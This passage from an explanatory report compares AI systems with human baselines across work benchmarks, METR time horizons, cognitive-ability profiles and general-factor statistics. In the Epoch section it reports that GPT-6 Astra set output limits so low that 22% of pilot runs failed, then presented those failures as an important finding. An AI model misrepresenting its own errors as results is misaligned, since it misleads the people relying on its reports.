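Disagreement among judges also raises low scores in a test of preference. GDPval judges agreed with each other 71% of the time. Suppose, ignoring ties, that one product is always really better and that each judge picks it 82.4% of the time. Two judges would then agree 71% of the time (0.824² + 0.176²). A model whose work was really better in only 2.5% of comparisons would appear to win 19% of them:

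(0.025 × 0.824) + (0.975 × 0.176) = 0.19

This effect could account for a good part of the gap, but 19% is still far below 47.6%.

The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval has many tasks that occur across professions, such as writing, web research and administration, which language models do comparatively well. The Remote Labor Index has much more design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Its projects are also longer and have more parts, so occasional mistakes add up, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi.

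In an October 2026 test, the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

In one of them, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A model can score 65% despite a mistake like this, because it still gets credit for the other requirements, but the mistake makes its conclusion worthless. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions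 of both leaders, and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and the staff now partly automate it. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to find out what AI still can't do well, but a test that drops each task once AI can do it well will produce low scores however much AI improves.

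All three tests leave out some of what professionals do. GDPval puts everything a model needs to know into the request, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request contained less context. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to anyone. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents would not imply that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

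Low acceptance rates can also make AI seem less useful than it is, because an unfinished floor plan may still save an architect an afternoon. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that professionals could save time and money by trying a model first and doing the work themselves if the result was not good enough. Those savings are often the relevant measure for deciding whether to buy an AI system, but acceptance rates matter more for judging whether AI can replace the architect.

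### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half of the time. The tasks are mostly in software and machine learning. METR times people with relevant expertise on them, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is:

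chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever the value of b. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours has these chances:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour 20 minutes | 90% |
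| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% |

A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half of the time on tasks that take a professional 12 hours. The model itself may finish in a few minutes. Because it fails the other half of the time, the horizon doesn't show that it can take over a 12-hour job. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that the horizon for 80% reliability is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the table. An employer who needs 99% reliability would have to limit this model to tasks of about seven minutes.

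From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and it has probably grown faster since. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. In January Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March that forecast looked much too low.

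The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, its limit can be estimated only from the few longest tasks. METR also often had to guess how long those tasks take people. In its January 2026 update, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. These results clearly show that horizons are getting longer, but the difference between a 12-hour and a 20-hour horizon may mean very little.

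### Long tasks are not always the hard ones

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is roughly true of software tasks. Margondai and colleagues report that horizons have doubled at broadly similar rates in nine domains, but two domains can improve at the same rate while one stays far behind the other.

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken freelancers, it found that models' success did not fall with length. If anything, it rose slightly. Some digital art and programming that takes a person hours takes a model minutes, but models still could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly. A single time horizon therefore cannot describe a model's performance on such a mixture.

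METR's own tests now include work that is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one task the models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The rapid growth in time horizons is therefore good evidence about software work but much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement.

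People also benefit more than AI agents from extra time in some kinds of work. Margondai and colleagues describe a comparison on machine learning research problems, published in 2025, in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the agents. Much better agents have since replaced those tested, but the result suggests that whether AI beats experts at research may depend on how much time they are given.

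### AI systems doing AI research

OpenAI's staff now hand much of their own work to agents, and the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated share of tasks agents completed without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

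The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a model learns) but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code (the software that runs a finished model for its users). Programming is usually among a language model's best skills, but that generalization is too broad to predict how well a model will do on a particular programming job.

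These rates suggest a much shorter horizon than METR's tests do. On the curve with b equal to 1, a 46% success rate at three hours implies a horizon of about 2.6 hours, and 35% at six hours implies about 3.2. METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 early in the year. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used different models and estimated the human times. But one would expect a shorter horizon on tasks from a working office, where instructions are often incomplete and the code depends on other people's code.

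The figures also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If they delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate can fall. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent use a day. OpenAI still describes people as central to developing AI.

AI systems now outdo specialists at choosing experiments, which is one part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. Compared with the best attempt on each problem from 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing for experiments. This efficiency has doubled about every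 three months since December 2025.

TasteVal's results can be reconciled with METR's finding that none of the tests designed by AI were useful. Choosing experiments and designing tests both call for research judgement, but the results of an experiment soon show whether it was a good choice, while a test's designer may not find out for months whether it measures anything interesting. TasteVal is strong evidence that models can exercise judgement when results guide them, but weaker evidence that they know which questions are worth asking, since the researchers supplied the eight problems.

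METR made a similar comparison to that of Dell'Acqua and colleagues, on a small scale, in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This pilot used a single task, and the result could be measured by timing the program. The difference between the two groups might have been quite different on a task like the brand problem, which included a misleading spreadsheet.

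### Medicine, forecasting, persuasion and robots

Some of the largest reported advantages for AI come from medicine, where the choice of human baseline matters a great deal. Margondai and colleagues discuss a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, and they were not allowed to search for information or ask a colleague. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The result is good evidence that the system diagnoses unusual cases better than a generalist working alone, but it doesn't show that the system is better than a hospital's doctors working together.

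Forecasting gives a fairer comparison because models can't have memorised answers that nobody knows when the questions appear. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier.

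In September, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, AFP reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Winning a contest with many entrants takes some luck as well as skill, but the two results together make it reasonable to treat the best AI forecasters as about level with professionals.

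Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are a more convincing measure of persuasion than asking people whether they changed their minds. Persuasiveness doesn't depend on being right. The consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand problem also gave more coherent advice but were wrong more often.

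Physical work remains much harder for AI systems. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best, the general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. But a simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of a real kitchen, such as wet plates and pets in the way. Robots in real homes succeeded at only 12% of household tasks, according to 2026 figures that Margondai and colleagues cite.

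The table sorts the main comparisons by how the best AI system did against the people in the second column. It omits the simulated humanoid because its score is hard to interpret without a human score on the same ten tasks. The baseline for household tasks is ordinary adults, since people seldom need professional training to do them. The GDPval result is the oldest of the work comparisons, and current models would very likely do better.

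| Task | Human baseline | Result for AI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Above** | | | |
| Choosing AI experiments | Best attempt from 24 experts | 2.3 times as efficient with computing | October 2026 |
| Raising donations | Professional canvassers | Nearly three times as effective | June 2026 |
| Persuading people | Debate champions | More persuasive | June 2026 |
| Diagnosing unusual cases | Generalist physicians without search or colleagues | 80–85.5% correct, against 20% | 2025 |
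| Single pieces of office and design work (GDPval) | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | As good or better about 71% of the time | December 2025 |
| **Near** | | | |
| Forecasting events | Team of ten professionals | 0.26 points per question behind | May–August 2026 |
| **Below** | | | |
| AI research tasks of two to four hours | OpenAI's staff | 46% completed without help | October 2026 |
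| Complete freelance projects | Freelancers who did the original work | 15.8% acceptable to a client | July 2026 |
| Research and design work at Epoch | Epoch's staff | No model met the standard | November 2026 |
| Designing tests of AI systems | METR's staff | No useful designs | November 2026 |
| Household tasks with a robot | Ordinary adults | 12% completed | 2026 |

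## 2023 to 2026: profiles built from human cognitive abilities

Testing an AI system on a list of tasks measures its performance only on those tasks, and under a framework such as Levels of AGI, a different list can give the same system a different rating. Several research groups have therefore tried to measure abilities such as memory and reasoning instead. There are far fewer abilities than tasks, and someone who knew a system's level on each ability, and which abilities a new job required, might be able to predict the system's performance on that job without testing it.

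*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* compares this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres helps more in predicting her next jump than knowing that she has cleared the bar in 85% of her attempts, because the bar may have been low in those attempts.

Employers seldom need to test human applicants this way. They ask about qualifications and experience and assume that any adult can remember yesterday's meeting, but they can't assume that of an AI system.

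### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The best-known list of human abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It draws on about a century of research in which psychologists gave people many different tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to do well in general knowledge quizzes, but vocabulary is less closely linked to the ability to rotate shapes in the mind. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to group the tests based on these patterns.

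The theory has three layers. The bottom layer consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which name goes with which face. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as visual processing. The top layer is a general factor, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

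Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) states that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier than knowledge does, and that processing speed peaks at around 18 or 19. These age differences are a good reason to treat them as separate abilities in people.

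### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to score how close a system is to AGI, which it defines as matching the range and quality of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It scores ten broad abilities out of 10 points each, so the total is a percentage. Physical skills and specialised professional knowledge don't count.

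| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Everyday physics, history, current affairs | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a manual, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, discovering a hidden rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, comparing two tunes | 2 | 4 |
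| Long-term memory storage | Retelling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising objects, rotating shapes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has several parts, most of them with a pass mark. In science, a system gets one point if it can earn the top grade in an American advanced school exam in physics, chemistry or biology, and two points if it can do so in two or all three subjects. For induction, the system solves Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver picks the shape that completes a pattern. It takes the test once with pictures and once with descriptions in words. Each time, it gets no points if it scores below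 the human median, one if it reaches the median and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. GPT-5 got two of the four possible points.

Pass marks make some of the zeros misleading. A system earns four points for not inventing facts if, without a search tool, it invents answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% and scored zero. A model that invented answers to 6% would also have scored zero, although it would be much more trustworthy.

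The AGI score also gives no credit for exceeding the human standard. GPT-5 reads and writes far faster than any person, but it gets the same points for speed as a system that only matches an educated adult. The score therefore measures how much of an adult's range of abilities a system covers, and a system with a low total could still be superhuman at several things.

Many educated adults would not score 100%, which requires a 90th-percentile result on the matrices, competition-level algebra and university calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, not just someone with a degree. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticise existing efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with people.

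The published scores are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models would probably do better. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which the test measures with a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The models that learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 had to do something similar. How they would score on the other nine abilities is unknown. In October 2025, Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028.

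### How a model can seem to remember

To test long-term memory storage, a tester gives the system some information, such as a 3,000-word story, an invented cipher or a request to always use the Oxford comma. After the system has gone through two days' or a week's worth of other experiences, the tester asks about the information in a new session with search and other external tools switched off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because their weights don't change after training, so a new session starts without any trace of the last one.

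Ordinary users may not notice this weakness, because software can hide it. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. If a program puts all earlier conversations into the window, the model can answer questions about them as if it remembered them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength, in this case working memory for text, to make up for a weakness.

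The workaround is expensive and has a limit. If a project produces 100,000 tokens of messages, documents and code a day, it will fill a million-token context window in ten days. After that, the program has to omit or summarise material, and it may lose a detail that matters a month later.

A search tool can hide two other weaknesses. One is the model's unreliable recall of facts from its training, since it can look up the date of a battle instead of guessing. The other is that the model has no record of its own experience. The web doesn't contain what a client said on Tuesday, and although a system can save that in a database and find it again, looking up notes is different from getting better at a job through practice.

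People use notebooks too, and someone who asks an assistant for a client's address doesn't care whether the answer comes from memory or notes. For short tasks, the difference may hardly matter. It matters more in work that lasts for months, where much of a person's value comes from what they learned on the job and never wrote down.

### Adding up ten abilities

The AGI score is the arithmetic mean of the ten results, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in any other. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would get nine points for those two abilities, although it is doubtful that a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent.

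A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is stricter. GPT-5's scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, and the zero, for memory storage, makes the mean zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 on memory storage, the product would have been 7,257,600 and the mean about 4.9, or 49%.

The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and takes the reciprocal of the result, is stricter still. The strictest rule takes the lowest score.

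| Rule | GPT-5's actual scores | With 1 point for memory storage | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 58% | A point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 37% | Strengths do little to make up for very low scores |
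| Lowest score | 0% | 10% | Strengths never make up for weaknesses |

It is hard to believe that one point on one ability takes a system from nothing to halfway. But gaining some long-term memory, after having none, also seems worth more than learning a little more about popular culture.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

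Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

Fourati replaces a score of 0 with one millionth to avoid multiplying by zero, which is why his geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% and not zero. If he had used one thousandth, it would have been about 31%. The result depends on an arbitrary choice, because nobody can measure the difference between a memory score of one millionth and one of one thousandth.

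The stricter averages also depend on how finely the test divides each ability. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning and missed the single point for adaptation. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the parts, that one zero lowers the reasoning score from 70% to 19%. If the test had treated adaptation as part of induction, GPT-5 would have scored 2 out of 5 on the combined part, and the same calculation would give 63%.

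Fourati argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 Pro scored a similar 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But the similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the 24% is a share of an adult's abilities and the 18% is a share of puzzles solved. The average person who tried the puzzles solved only about half of them.

How much one ability makes up for another depends on the work, so no formula can determine it. A translator with no long-term memory might manage very well with a glossary, but a project manager with the same deficit would be in constant trouble. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, and concede that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They chose equal weights because nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI systems. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts results on other tests, but this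 may not be true of machines.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a plan for measuring profiles without a total score. Eight of its ten faculties are meant as basic building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's ability to monitor and control its own thinking, for instance by noticing that it doesn't know something. Executive functions include planning and resisting an automatic response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the rest.

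The plan has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers can't see them or train on them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and the same access to tools.
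3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms, and state how uncertain the figure is.

Percentiles avoid the problem with pass marks, because a small improvement usually produces only a small change in percentile. But they require a large sample. In a sample of 200, only two people are in the top 1%, so claims about the 99th percentile would depend heavily on who happened to take part.

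The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, because many of the tests needed to profile real ones didn't exist yet. Good tests were especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests for other faculties were public, so models might have trained on the answers.

Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about what to test. They want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the model from the software around it. Under this approach, a product that saves notes and consults them later could score well on memory even if the model's weights never change. The AGI score's memory tests are designed to exclude such external help.

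Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if the whole system is tested, the same model counts as more intelligent when it is given better software. This is awkward, because a person does not become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The effect of better software can be large, as it was for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A buyer needs the score for the complete product, but a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned needs the score without the extra software. Publishing both scores would also show how much the software contributes.

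### Measuring what a task demands

A profile can't predict success at a new task unless someone also measures the abilities it requires. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues introduced a method for this called ADeLe, which *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* adopted in August 2026. Experts write a scale for each ability, with a description and examples for every level. A language model then uses the scales to rate how much of each ability thousands of existing benchmark questions require. The questions a system gets right and wrong show roughly where its limit lies on each scale.

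The 2026 study uses scales from 0, meaning that a question doesn't need the ability, to 5, a level that only a small minority of people would reach. For each ability, it subtracts the question's level from the system's level to get a margin. It then combines the margins into a single number, m, and calculates the chance of a correct answer:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + m))

The constant a adjusts for how hard the questions are overall. Suppose a is 0 and a question requires level 2 in language and level 3 in planning. A system with level 4 in language and level 2 in planning has margins of 2 and −1. If strengths make up for weaknesses, m is the average margin, 0.5, and the chance of success is 62%. If only the weakest ability counts, m is −1 and the chance is 27%. The study uses a rule between the two, which gives 41%.

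This is the aggregation problem again, but here evidence could settle it, because researchers can check which rule best predicts the answers of real systems. The study's researchers instead chose their rule by simulating 20 systems and checking how well the method recovered their known abilities. The simulated systems followed whichever rule was being tested, so the results show that the method works if the rule is correct, but not whether the rule is correct.

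### Matching abilities to jobs

The researchers began with 18 abilities. They dropped attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later) because the two models that labelled the questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed about those abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that required one ability often required others too. They then used 19,535 questions to profile six models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano. None of the six was a leading model by the end of 2026.

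The table gives averages across the six models.

| Ability | Correct answers on questions that need it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for facts | 59.0% | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.1 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.0 |
| Combining and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.7 |
| Memory for events | 56.0% | 3.2 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3% | 2.0 |
| Reasoning about causes and tools | 56.8% | 1.2 |
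| Tracking hidden objects | 45.8% | 0.3 |

The estimated levels differ much more than the percentages of correct answers, partly because the method accounts for the difficulty of the questions. More than half of the questions that needed planning needed only the lowest level of planning, so getting many of them wrong suggests low planning ability. But level 2 in language isn't assumed to be as hard as level 2 in planning, so the profile is better for comparing two models' planning than for comparing one model's planning with its language ability.

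The six profiles had similar shapes. The better models led mainly in planning and combining information, and the six differed less in knowledge and language. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning, and Gemini 3 Flash was next with 2.37. Gemini 3 Flash also helped label the questions. The researchers argue that labelling questions is different from answering them. That is reasonable, but a labeller from outside the six would have removed the doubt about bias.

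To find out what jobs require, the study surveyed 410 workers in six fields, from warehousing to programming. Each picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, chose the five abilities it would need most and divided 100 points among them. Problem solving and decision making ranked at or near the top in every field. Most activities relied on the same few abilities, chiefly planning, language, and memory for facts, procedures and the current task. The fields differed in the less important abilities. Warehouse workers gave more points to finding their way around, and hospitality workers gave more to understanding what others think and feel.

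The researchers then calculated a suitability score for each model and activity, using a geometric mean weighted by the workers' points. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities. When the researchers varied how far strengths could make up for weaknesses, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place in only one activity, administration, and only under an extreme setting. Researching, administration and analysing data came out as the best candidates for AI overall because they combined high suitability with importance to the job.

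An employer choosing among these six models would have had little need for the profiles, because the model ranked first overall was also the best for every activity. Profiles would be more useful for choosing between systems with different strengths, or for deciding which parts of a job to leave to people. The second use requires knowing how well a system must do each part. The survey measured how important each ability was, but not what level of it was needed. For example, language is important both for greeting a hotel guest and for negotiating a contract, but negotiating requires far more language ability.

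The survey also relied on workers noticing which abilities they use. They seldom chose keeping track of hidden objects, spatial reasoning or monitoring their own thinking, probably because people do these things without effort. A warehouse worker has to remember that a box still exists when another box hides it, but few people would put this in a job description. The models' estimated level was also lowest for tracking hidden objects. The suitability scores may therefore be too high for jobs that need an ability that workers overlooked and models are weak in.

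### Do human abilities fit machines?

Psychologists derived the abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from patterns in people's test scores, and those patterns needn't hold for machines. Cattell thought that people use fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge, so someone who could hardly reason would be unlikely to learn much history or science. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 scored 9 for knowledge and 0 for storing new memories. In a person, GPT-5's combination would suggest a brain injury late in life, but it is normal in a language model because training supplies the knowledge and then stops.

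Models can also be uneven within an ability that seems unified in people. According to Khoja and Hiscott, leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they get the puzzles in words instead of pictures. Models also do much worse on another kind of logic puzzle when the picture is enlarged but the logic stays the same, a change a person would barely notice. GPT-5 may therefore have lost some of its reasoning points because of poor vision, and someone who relied on the reasoning score alone might try to improve the model's reasoning when the problem is its vision.

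The two lists of abilities also differ. Reading, writing and mathematics make up a fifth of the AGI score, but Google DeepMind's plan has no separate faculty for literacy or mathematics. It does have faculties for attention and metacognition, which the AGI score does not list separately. Both lists have ten entries and draw on decades of research about people, so at least some of the boundaries between abilities must be a matter of choice.

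Aguilera Briones considers it an open question whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person, and points out that evidence from people can't answer it. A model might pass a test of understanding people's beliefs because its training data contained many stories like the one in the test. Changing the story would help show whether the model relies on that similarity.

A simpler defence of using human abilities doesn't depend on how machines work inside. People need to remember, plan and see to do their jobs, so a system that can't do one of these things, and has no way around it, will fail at some of the work. For this purpose, the list only has to include what human work requires. Burnell and colleagues take a similar view, and in their plan they consider what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. This argument is enough to justify using the abilities as a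 checklist for finding gaps, but not to justify using them to predict performance on a new task.

So far there is little evidence that the profiles predict performance at work. Hendrycks and colleagues say the AGI score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues say their tests can't replace trying a system on the actual job. The workplace study didn't compare its suitability scores with how well the models did any of the 18 activities. It describes the scores as a way to choose what to try first.

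Results from OpenAI suggest that ten broad abilities may be too few. Its agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the software that serves finished models. Both tasks draw on reading, reasoning and knowledge of computing, so a profile with one score per ability would not easily explain the gap. Demand scales might explain it better if writing the serving software requires much higher levels of the same abilities. Researchers could test this by labelling several hundred real work tasks on those scales, using the profiles to predict which tasks each system would complete, and checking whether the predictions are more accurate than guesses based on the system's average score.

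## 1904 to 2026: statistics of generality and unevenness

A system's average score is a good guide to how it will do on a new task only if systems that do well on some tasks usually do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people and proposed that all mental tests partly measure a single general ability, which he called g. Researchers have since looked for a similar general factor in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

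They found a strong general factor. But a general factor describes a group of models, and it can be very strong even if every model in the group is uneven. Measuring the unevenness of a single model requires other statistics.

### How to extract a general factor

Principal component analysis is a common way to look for a general factor in a table of scores. Suppose three models take two tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 1, standardised | Test 2, standardised |
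|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 10 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| Newer | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Newest | 80 | 70 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The method has three steps:

1. Standardise each test by subtracting the models' average score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Here the averages are 50 and 40, and both standard deviations are about 24.5.
2. Give each test a weight, so that the weighted total varies as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation. Here both weights are 0.71, and the totals are −1.73, 0 and 1.73.
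3. Divide the variance of the totals by the number of tests. Here that is 2 ÷ 2, or 100%.

The weighted total is the first principal component. In this example it accounts for all the variation, so one number per model is enough to reconstruct the whole table.

Real tests don't correlate perfectly. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

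share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance for two tests but only 54% for twelve. It would still explain 50% for two uncorrelated tests. A percentage from a study with four or five benchmarks is therefore hard to compare with one from a study with forty.

### General factors in language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, using scores from the website Hugging Face. They had started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50%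 in people. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with the steepest gains up to about 10 billion weights.

The factor may look stronger than it is. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and none measured spatial ability. Some had thousands of questions, so luck had little effect on the scores. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than in people. Many of the 591 models were probably also modified versions of the same few originals, since Ilić and Gignac identified duplicates largely by their scores, names and sizes.

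In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) studied a smaller group of better-known models. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation.

The gap between 66% and 90% is partly due to different methods. Ilić and Gignac used a form of factor analysis that separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each, and they also allowed for a second factor in reading and knowledge. Principal component analysis does not separate the two, and on their data it would have given at least 75%, because the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

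Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, leaving out the science benchmark:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He suggests that general ability was most dominant when every developer was building larger models, and weakened when some began to train models specifically to reason. That is plausible, since training with verifiable rewards helps mathematics much more than it helps general knowledge. But the last period has only four models. If four models had random scores on four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variation on average, so we can infer almost nothing from the 64%. The fall from 92% to 80% is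 based on eight and seven models, which is more but still very few.

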